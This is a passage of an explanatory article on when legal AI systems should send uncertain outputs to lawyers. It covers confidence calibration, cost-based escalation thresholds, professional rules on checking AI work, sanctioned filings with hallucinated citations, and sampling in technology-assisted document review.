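# Escalation and deferral in legal AI: sending uncertain outputs to human lawyers

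## What it means for a legal AI system to escalate to a lawyer

Legal AI systems draft contracts, search case law, sort documents and answer questions about the law. Most of the newer ones run on large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece and can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Escalation is the step in a workflow that sends an item to a person with the authority or expertise to decide it, usually a lawyer in legal work. The difficulty is choosing which items to send so that a lawyer can catch errors before they reach the client without having to read everything, which would leave little benefit from using the system.

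A supplier sends a manufacturer a confidentiality agreement, and a purchasing manager uploads it to the legal department's AI system to ask whether she can sign. The model reads the agreement alongside the manufacturer's playbook, which sets out the contract terms the company prefers, those it accepts and those that need approval. It rates the three-year term as acceptable, and also clause 7, on the return of documents, with a confidence of 91%, meaning a 91% probability that the output is correct. The legal department has set a threshold of 95%, below which outputs go to a lawyer, so the 91% score is the trigger for escalation. The workflow holds back the answer and puts the agreement in a lawyer's queue with clause 7 marked. The lawyer finds a sentence in the clause that makes the company pay the supplier's legal costs in any dispute over lost documents, deletes it and approves the rest.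 The manager returns the amended agreement to the supplier.

If the system had only declined to answer, it would have abstained, leaving the manager with a deadline, an unsigned agreement and nobody assigned to help. Deferral is abstention followed by escalation, meaning that the system leaves the decision to a person and the item reaches that person. The process can fail in two ways. If clause 7 had scored 97% and the manager had signed, the result would have been an escaped error, which is a wrong output acted on without a lawyer's review. If the clause had been harmless, as the model classified it, the lawyer would have spent time on a needless escalation.

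### Reasons to escalate

The agreement in the example needed a lawyer because the model might have been wrong, and it was. Other agreements need a lawyer even when the model reads them correctly. Suppose the agreement also binds "the affiliates listed in Schedule A", but nobody uploaded Schedule A. The model can read the uploaded text correctly and still have no support for its answer. A better model would not help, because someone has to find the schedule. Or suppose the agreement contains unlimited liability, which the playbook reserves for the general counsel. The general counsel must then decide, even if the model's confidence is 99.9%. Similarly, a lawyer who signs a court filing has a professional duty to answer for it, however high the software's score was.

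Confidence scores do badly at detecting that something is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with passages from American court opinions in which a blank replaces the court's description of an earlier case's holding. The model has to pick the holding from a list or choose "none of these". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir swapped the right holding for a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items where the right holding was on the list, compared with fewer than 8% for each of the generative models. In a law office, the wrong picks could become escaped errors, and the false alarms could become needless escalations. For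 the missing schedule, a checklist of required documents, run before the model answers, is probably the safer trigger.

Some written escalation rules still depend on the model reading the contract correctly. A rule based on the contract's value can use the number in the purchasing record, but a rule based on unlimited liability works only if the model recognises unlimited liability in whatever words the supplier's lawyer chose. If the model misses it, the rule won't send the contract to a lawyer.

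### Where the lawyer's review takes place

A company can have a lawyer read every output before anyone uses it, or only the outputs that the system escalates. It can also let people use the outputs and have a lawyer check a sample afterwards. Many arrangements combine these approaches.

Having lawyers read every output takes the most time and still lets errors through. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. A lawyer who has read forty agreements in a day without finding a problem may well do this.

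Reviewing only the escalated items saves time but can let errors through, and two quantities measure this tradeoff. Coverage is the share of items the system handles without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. If 1,000 agreements arrive in a month and the system escalates 200, coverage is 80%. If four of the other 800 answers are wrong, selective risk is 4/800, or 0.5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks outputs sensibly, also lowers selective risk. Error rates can use different denominators, so it is worth checking which one a quoted figure uses. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study of automated triage in human rights cases, also reports escaped errors as a share of all cases, which in this example would be 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

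The lawyers' own errors belong in the account as well. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the reliability of the whole arrangement as

reliability = coverage × (success rate on released items) + (1 − coverage) × (success rate of human review).

If the lawyers in the invented month get 98% of their 200 agreements right, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 98%, or 99.2%. Four of the month's eight errors then come from the 200 agreements that a lawyer read.

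Chatrath and colleagues applied the formula to 16 AI agents auditing 750 clinical cases, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which audits went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability together with human reviewers, GPT-5.4 had to hand over 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less human review, despite nearly equal accuracy, because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The study covers medicine rather than law, and its result depends on an assumed success rate for the reviewers.

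Sampling afterwards comes too late for the agreement that the manager has already signed, but it provides an estimate of selective risk. An office that reviews only escalated items has no other way to get this estimate, because nobody checks the rest. Small samples give poor estimates when errors are rare. For example, a sample of 100 of the 800 agreements would contain, on average, half an error.

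### Where a confidence score comes from

Escalation depends on the system's confidence score. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the usual sources of a language model's score into token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's stated confidence. A check by a second model is another common source.

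A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each one given all the text before it. Averaging these probabilities over the final answer gives a confidence score that takes little extra computation. However, the average measures how well the answer follows from the preceding text, which may already contain the mistake. If the model misreads clause 7 in its reasoning, it then gives the answer "acceptable" a probability near 1 because that answer follows from the misreading. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems with small open models. On a hard set, Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of the answers right, and the confidence computed from its answer tokens was off by 62 percentage points on average. Averaging over the whole chain of reasoning reduced the gap to 46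 points, and a correction fitted to labelled examples reduced the gap for the answer-token score to about 6. Such corrections transfer poorly, though. In the same paper, a correction fitted to a Qwen model made the Llama model's calibration much worse on the same problems. A legal department that corrects its scores on confidentiality agreements therefore cannot assume the correction will work for leases or for the vendor's next model. Some vendors do not expose token probabilities at all.

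Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is possible with any product, but the results in law have been poor. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer services on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0%, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in 6.7%. The prompt told each system to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues acknowledge may have raised these rates.

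Newer models can still be overconfident, and they differ a good deal from one another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence in the answers it was surest of, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, with mild overconfidence in the harder condition, where the evidence was buried. A buyer cannot infer calibration from accuracy. Across the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for a law office because the hard questions are the ones a lawyer most needs to see.

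A badly calibrated confidence score can still help rank outputs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures and then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. Even so, more often than not, it had given higher chances to the conjectures it resolved than to those it didn't. A legal department could use a score like that to decide which agreements a lawyer reads first, but not how many to leave unread.

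A developer can also run the same question many times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of correctness. This catches errors that vary from run to run but misses those that repeat. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all of 15 extra runs. They scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a leading consistency method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors were a larger share of their errors.

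Changes in the law are an obvious source of errors that a model repeats consistently. When a legislature changes a rule, decades of judgments under the old rule remain in the training data. John and colleagues got their weakest results on ten scenarios centred on a 2018 amendment to Indian law on enforcing contracts, where accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%. They suspect that older judgments in the training data were the cause, but their study design could not confirm it. If they are right, a model asked the same question fifteen times would give the old rule every time.

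A second model might catch errors that the first keeps repeating, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%, and that adding signals from another model improved detection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided. That tendency may well explain the difference between the two results, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found it again in recent systems from competing companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at judging which of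 two responses was better, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

A second check is still useful. In Demir's test, accepting the best generative model's answer only when a decision model such as Jev agreed halved the number of wrong citations. But when two strong models agree on clause 7, their answers are far from independent.

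### Weighing the cost of review against the cost of an error

Given a usable score, where should the threshold sit? Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *R* the cost of a lawyer's review and *E* the cost of an error that goes out. Using the output without review costs *pE* on average. Sending it to a lawyer who catches every error costs *R*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *pE* > *R*, that is, when

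*p* > *R* / *E*.

If a review costs 150 and an error costs 20,000 (both invented figures), the limit is 150 / 20,000, or 0.75%, so the system should escalate every output whose confidence is below 99.25%. The 95% threshold that the manufacturer's legal department chose would be far too low at these costs, because an output at exactly 95% has an expected loss of 1,000, while a review costs 150.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off in machine character recognition between misreading a character and rejecting it, a choice now called the reject option. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two lines of work that followed. In one, developers leave the model unchanged and set a threshold on its confidence. In the other, they train the model to answer and to reject at the same time. The paper finds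 that the apparent advantage of training models to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

Chow's problem ended with the rejection. Research on "learning to defer" takes up what happens next and asks who receives the case and how good that person is at it. The cost rule can absorb a simple version of the question. Let the lawyer miss a share *m* of the errors that reach her. A reviewed output now costs *R* + *mpE*, and escalation is cheaper when

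*p* > (*R* / *E*) / (1 − *m*).

If the lawyer misses three errors in ten (*m* = 0.3), the limit rises from 0.75% to 0.75% / 0.7, or 1.07%. Outputs with an error probability between the two figures no longer justify a review, because the review catches fewer errors. The rule therefore sends fewer outputs to a hurried lawyer. An office might do better to give her more time, which the formula does not include as an option.

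The rule also assumes that someone can estimate the cost of an error. Demir, who weighs wrong citations against needless reviews in a similar way, knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. The ratio in the invented example is 133. The rule further assumes that every error costs the same, although a missed indemnity and a missed notice period do not. Finally, it treats *m* as fixed. Chatrath and colleagues point out that escalation selects the cases that reach reviewers, who may therefore face harder work and perform worse than their record on ordinary cases suggests.

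The rule's most important assumption is that the system's confidence is calibrated. Suppose the system gives an agreement 99.5%, which clears the threshold, but outputs with that score are right only 82% of the time. Releasing each one without review saves 150 but carries an expected loss of 3,600. Calibration errors of that size are common. On 200 human rights cases, Saka measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 20 for GPT-5.5, before any correction, while the threshold in the example allows an error rate of only 0.75%. A confidence scale from 1 to 10 cannot express a threshold of 99.25%. To claim with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate among released outputs is below 0.75%, an office would need about 400 of them in a row without an error. Saka's study shows how a statistical guarantee can replace trust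 in the raw score.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, explains why it cannot fix a score that ranks cases in the wrong order. A system that is right on 95% of agreements and gives every one a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but under the cost rule it would send all 1,000 agreements to the lawyer.

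## Lawyers' duty to check AI work, and filings in which the check failed

A law office cannot set its escalation threshold by cost alone, because its lawyers answer to regulators and courts even for work they did not read. Regulators in England and Wales and bar authorities in the United States let the depth of review vary with the task and the risk, and do not require a lawyer to review every output of an AI system. But a lawyer must check every authority cited in a document that goes to a court.

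### How much a lawyer may leave unread

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, revised its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June 2026. The SRA expects firms to match supervision to risk, which depends partly on how badly defective work could hurt the client and partly on how much judgement the work takes. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For low-risk, standardised work, a small sample may be enough if it includes work that the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. Most of the guidance concerns junior staff. A short section on AI asks for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI outputs, but does not ask for a lawyer to read each one. It leaves ultimate responsibility with an authorised person, such as a solicitor.

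The SRA also accepts escalation in litigation work. A solicitor who delegates can give instructions for each matter or set up a standard process under which staff send any non-standard issue to the supervisor, much as they would under a contract playbook.

Two fictional case studies from the SRA show how supervision can fail. In one, a partner looks at the lease advice of six paralegals only when one of them brings her a tricky question. A housing developer changes its standard lease, but the paralegals keep using the old template, and nobody notices for over five years. The paralegals didn't escalate the problem because they didn't know about it. A model that repeats an outdated rule with high confidence would fail in the same way. In the other case study, a firm has so much high-risk work that its supervisors check only a small sample. The SRA does not accept volume as a reason for this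 and says that such a firm should staff its supervision to match the work. The firm therefore cannot simply lower the confidence threshold for escalating AI outputs until its existing lawyers can handle the queue.

The American Bar Association (ABA) took a similar position in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI (GAI). The opinion is advisory, because each state sets the rules that bind its lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion as saying that the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has a tool summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

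The ABA does not say how large the smaller set should be or how many errors are too many. By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer's legal department would need to test the tool on about 400 contracts in a row without an error, and few lawyers are likely to test that many before relying on a tool.

The ABA also suggests that a lawyer's good experience with a tool can justify less checking. A commentator in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target", and experience with a tool may not hold after an update. The objection applies equally to the contract test, but it supports repeating the test whenever the vendor changes the model rather than going back to reading everything.

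Lawyers have little discretion over checking AI work in court documents. The ABA expects them to review AI output, including its citations, before they submit it to a court. In a warning notice issued on 17 August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA wants solicitors to be sure that every case they name is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and supports the argument. Solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action. In the same notice, the SRA asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" to AI generally, which leaves solicitors more flexibility outside court documents.

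Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered but declined to adopt a certification rule. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes such a rule as requiring lawyers and people without lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy.

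An escalation system should therefore include "this document is going to a court" among its written triggers, alongside unlimited liability, and no confidence score should override it. The SRA has also warned against letting AI systems assess themselves, in an earlier report covered by Legal Futures in *SRA: Lawyers “must not trust AI to judge its own accuracy”*. A firm that wants to rely on a confidence score outside court work would have to show, from its own lawyers' corrections, that the score tracks accuracy.

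### Three filings from 2026

*Cork v Smith* began as a block transfer, a routine insolvency application that judges almost always decide without a hearing. A junior associate at Pinsent Masons, a global law firm, used AI to research insolvency law. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), the tool produced a hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported) in place of the text of Insolvency Rule 12.37(5), and the firm relied on it in a letter to the court. Judge Mullen became suspicious. On 14 April the firm sent a second letter, also prepared with AI, to explain the first, and the judge found the explanation "impossible to accept".

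The associate had no reason to think that the tool had verified the rule. Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the tool's answers repeatedly carried warnings to check the material against authoritative legal sources. Other lawyers were involved too. The judge discussed two experienced solicitors by name. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*, he accepted that they were probably under considerable pressure, but not that pressure excused a failure to check. The SRA's enquiries cover three solicitors, from junior to partner, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026), which also identifies the tool as an internal AI system. Comparing the quoted rule with the published rule would have taken a few minutes. A senior colleague who sees only the finished letter does not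 see the warnings in the chat window.

The check on the second letter failed at a different stage. The judge had already asked about the error, so the firm knew which passage was in doubt, but someone went back to AI for the answer. Once a lawyer or judge has questioned an item, a person needs to work through it from the original sources.

At Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, errors got past two sets of safeguards. In April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in the American insolvency proceedings of Prince Global Holdings. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the motion contained fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities, which the firm later listed in a schedule for the judge. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, wrote to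 the judge on 18 April, ten days after the filing.

Dietderich did not claim that the tool had misled anyone about what it had verified. The firm had more safeguards than many, including AI policies, mandatory AI training and a standard review before filing. In Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026), Dietderich concedes that the firm had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations. The standard review also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. The second reader may well have assumed that the first had opened the cases.

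*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's motion. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, believing it was accurate. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations in the filing that the cited decisions either did not contain or did not support. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The clerk had correctly escalated the draft, but the lawyer, who had the authority to decide, relied on the model's corrections without checking them.

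Tools built for lawyers have not prevented such errors. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research assistant sold with the Westlaw legal database. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools of this kind, which retrieve documents before generating text. In August, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reported that a law firm acting for the insurer State Farm had admitted citing nonexistent cases and quotations in its pretrial motions. Some lawyers cite invented cases without opening an AI product. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited one to the High Court after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).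 A firm that checks only the drafts it knows to be AI-assisted would miss such a citation.

### How courts have responded

Courts began with fines. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have since become more varied. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required certifications from their firm for two years. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat.

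A high accuracy rate does not protect a lawyer from sanctions for fake citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which the lawyer pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the rest. He had cited many of the fake cases after learning of the problem. A judge sees one false authority in ten, even though a developer could report 90% accuracy as a strong benchmark result.

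Admitting an error promptly seems to lower the penalty. Vaquill AI read several of the leading orders and found that judges in the Fifth and Ninth Circuits had written that lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had admitted the problem promptly. The Ninth Circuit instructs a lawyer who learns of an error to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source". Escalation therefore has to continue after filing. If a client or an opponent reports a bad citation, someone must already have the job of checking it and telling the court.

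### What the count of cases leaves out

Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material, had recorded 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI downloaded the American entries on 12 October and sorted them by who had used the AI. People without a lawyer accounted for 885, lawyers for 587, and others, such as experts and judges, for the remaining 20 or so. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. The United Kingdom has far fewer cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate count by a barrister, reached its hundredth case on 28 October, including cases in which AI use is only suspected.

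Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content, whether or not it punished anyone. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI is unknown. If lawyers had filed 100,000 of them in 2025 and 500,000 in 2026 (both figures are invented), the 207 and 361 cases would mean that the rate of detected failures fell by about two-thirds while the count rose. The count may also be rising because judges and opponents now know what to look for.

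The database also misses most failures that nobody caught in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons to expect an undercount. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, courts do not mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings Charlotin cannot easily find. Contract errors may also never reach a court. If the purchasing manager had signed the manufacturer's agreement with clause 7 intact, no judge would have seen the error unless the supplier later sued. Fabricated cases dominate the database partly because they are easier to prove than a misread indemnity.

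Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In October 2025, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may have fewer people to check citations, but they also handle a great deal of ordinary litigation, and the analysis does not count their AI-assisted filings, so it cannot establish their failure rate. A buyer also cannot use the database to choose a product, because 466 of the 587 lawyer entries list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

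### Experiments on catching the errors

Measuring how often a check works requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are, and medicine has better experiments of this kind than law. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

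In the earlier cost rule, *m* is the share of errors the reviewer misses. The experienced radiologists' *m* would be about 0.54, which would raise the manufacturer's limit from 0.75% to about 1.6%. The inexperienced group's *m* of 0.8 would raise it to about 3.8%. In legal work that matters, a limit that high is a reason to find a better reviewer.

Unlike a radiologist judging an image, a lawyer can look up a citation to settle whether the case exists. The experiment therefore probably applies better to a lawyer deciding whether clause 7 is acceptable than to one checking a list of authorities. Errors were also common in the experiment, at 12 in 40. The study doesn't show whether a lawyer who meets one error in 200 agreements would be less alert or would have more time for each suspicious one.

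The closest study in law is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which upper-year law students did six legal tasks. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources before it writes. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained more. The researchers did not plant errors, so they could not tell whether the students using Vincent AI checked more carefully or had fewer errors to catch. The participants were students, and o1-preview is now an old model.

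### Careless lawyers or too much to check

Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an ABA task force on AI, thinks the remedy is obvious. "Just do your job and read the cases," he told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times. Much in the 2026 filings supports him. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons needed no unusual skill to look up an insolvency rule, and Sullivan & Cromwell broke protocols it already had. Lawyers had a duty to read their authorities long before language models existed. On this view, an office needs a named lawyer who signs for each filing and faces consequences if she has not checked it. A better confidence score would add little, because anyone who opened the source in these cases could have seen the errors.

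The opposing view is that if reviewers miss errors because they have too much to read, requiring them to read everything makes each reading worse. A second tired reader may also catch little that the first missed. AI lets one lawyer produce more drafts in a day than she could once write in a week, and each draft still takes human time to check. AFP reports that Charlotin's data suggest time pressure is a factor, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency one. An office that takes this view will send its lawyers fewer items and give them more time for each.

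After reading hundreds of cases from outside the UK, Lee writes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that there is no single explanation. Some lawyers misunderstood the tool, some supervised badly and some were under pressure. That seems right, and it conflicts less with Schlegel's view than it appears to. Schlegel is right about who is at fault when a fake case reaches a court. But after three years of well-publicised sanctions, hundreds of lawyers still failed to make the check in 2026. An office whose workflow depends on every lawyer remembering to look up every citation is relying on the step that failed in these filings.

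Software can also look up citations, and it doesn't get tired. Before a lawyer sees a draft, a program can extract each citation, search for it in court records and compare any quotation with the text of the decision. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that Free Law Project, an American non-profit, builds for this kind of check. Such a check would probably have flagged the fabricated cases in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion and the invented quotations in Louisiana. It would have caught the false insolvency rule only if it covered legislation as well as cases. Hicks also warns of arguments that quietly hurt the client, and those can rest on real, accurately quoted authorities. Lee likewise expects citation checkers to help with obvious fabrications but not to solve the whole problem.

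The program should check that the cited cases exist before the lawyer reviews the draft, so that she can spend her time on whether each case supports the argument, which the program cannot settle. If the check runs only after she has approved the draft, she has to reopen work that she considers finished. A failed citation should go to her with the mismatch marked. Sending it back to the model to be fixed without her knowledge would repeat what happened in Louisiana, since the new citation could be wrong in a way that is harder to see.

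A lookup can fail on a genuine citation, because many state trial court decisions are in no database that the program can search. The lawyer will therefore have some needless escalations to clear. When every citation in a brief passes, she may read the brief less carefully, but she still has to read the cases, because the program has confirmed only that they exist and contain the quoted words.

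## Document review in litigation: machine ranking, lawyer review and sampling

In document review, serious errors often involve documents that no lawyer opens, whereas a lawyer who reads a brief has any false citation in front of her. Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over the documents that answer the other side's written requests, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to find them. Lawyers call these documents responsive or, more loosely, relevant. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a 2012 survey in which review made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Litigants have used such software for more than a decade to decide what to leave unread, so document review has an unusually long history of using scores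 to decide what to send to lawyers.

### Which documents a lawyer reads

Technology-assisted review (TAR) starts with lawyers reading a few documents and labelling each one relevant or not. The software learns which words tend to appear in the relevant ones and scores every other document for likely relevance. Lawyers label more documents, the software updates the ranking, and eventually the legal team chooses a cutoff score. No lawyer reads the documents that score below it. The cutoff works like the threshold for confidentiality agreements, except that here a high score sends the document to a lawyer.

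In the older design, lawyers label a fixed training set, and the team tests the software against a separate set of labelled documents. Training ends when more labels stop improving the results, and the team then sorts the whole collection by final score. Lawyers read the documents above the cutoff, or the team relies on the scores alone to classify the rest. *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (2019) describes the second option as attractive when time or money is short. The team can choose the training documents at random or have the software select those it is least certain about. Selecting by uncertainty sends many uncertain documents to a lawyer early, because their labels improve the software most. Documents that are still uncertain when training ends are handled like any others, according to which side of the cutoff they fall on.

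In continuous active learning, lawyers always read the highest-scoring unread documents, and the software updates the ranking after each batch, so there is no separate training stage. Lawyers reach a document in the middle of the ranking only after they have read those above it or new labels have raised its score, and it goes unread if the team stops before then.

Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), simulated these designs on eight review tasks, with collections of roughly 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. They counted the documents a reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones. Continuous active learning required between 4,000 and 18,000, depending on the task. Training on random documents required between 7,000 and 99,000, even with the best training-set size chosen in hindsight. Training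 on uncertain documents nearly matched continuous active learning when the training set was the best size, but a poor guess at the size meant far more reading. In one task, the reviewer had to read 7,000 documents in total with a training set of 5,000, but 237,000 with a training set of 2,000.

Random training can also lead the software to misjudge a rare kind of document with high confidence. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 would contain about 100 spreadsheets, quite possibly none of them relevant, and the software might then score all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Sending uncertain documents to a lawyer wouldn't catch the error, because the software wouldn't flag the spreadsheets as uncertain. The continuous method can also fail if it starts badly. When a random starting set contained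 only two relevant documents, one task required reviewing 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. Starting from a simple keyword search avoided the problem.

### Measuring what the lawyers never saw

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and a lawyer can estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded pile.

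Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Lawyers read the top 200,000 in the ranking and find 90,000 relevant, so the ranking's precision is 45%. The team discards the other 800,000 unread. A lawyer then reads 2,400 of those, picked at random, and finds 24 relevant ones:

elusion = 24 / 2,400 = 1%

documents missed = 1% × 800,000 = 8,000

recall = 90,000 / (90,000 + 8,000) = 91.8%.

In the terms used for the confidentiality agreements, coverage is 80% and elusion is the selective risk. Another random sample would probably contain a few more or fewer than 24 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 0.64% to 1.48%, which corresponds to 5,100 to 11,900 missed documents and recall of 88% to 95%.

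A low elusion figure doesn't guarantee high recall. If the lawyers had found only 4,000 relevant documents among the 200,000, the same sample would imply that the review missed 8,000 of 12,000 relevant documents, and recall would be 33%. For this reason, Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading 3% elusion as 97% recall. The mistake is easiest to make when relevant documents are rare, as they often are in litigation.

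The calculation also assumes the lawyers' labels are correct. The lawyers rejected 110,000 of the documents they read. If a tenth of those were relevant, the review missed another 11,000 and its recall was about 83%, but the sample of the unread pile would not detect these errors.

Lawyers' impressions are a poor substitute for sampling. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced practitioners believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when the searches had found about 20%.

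### What courts have asked for

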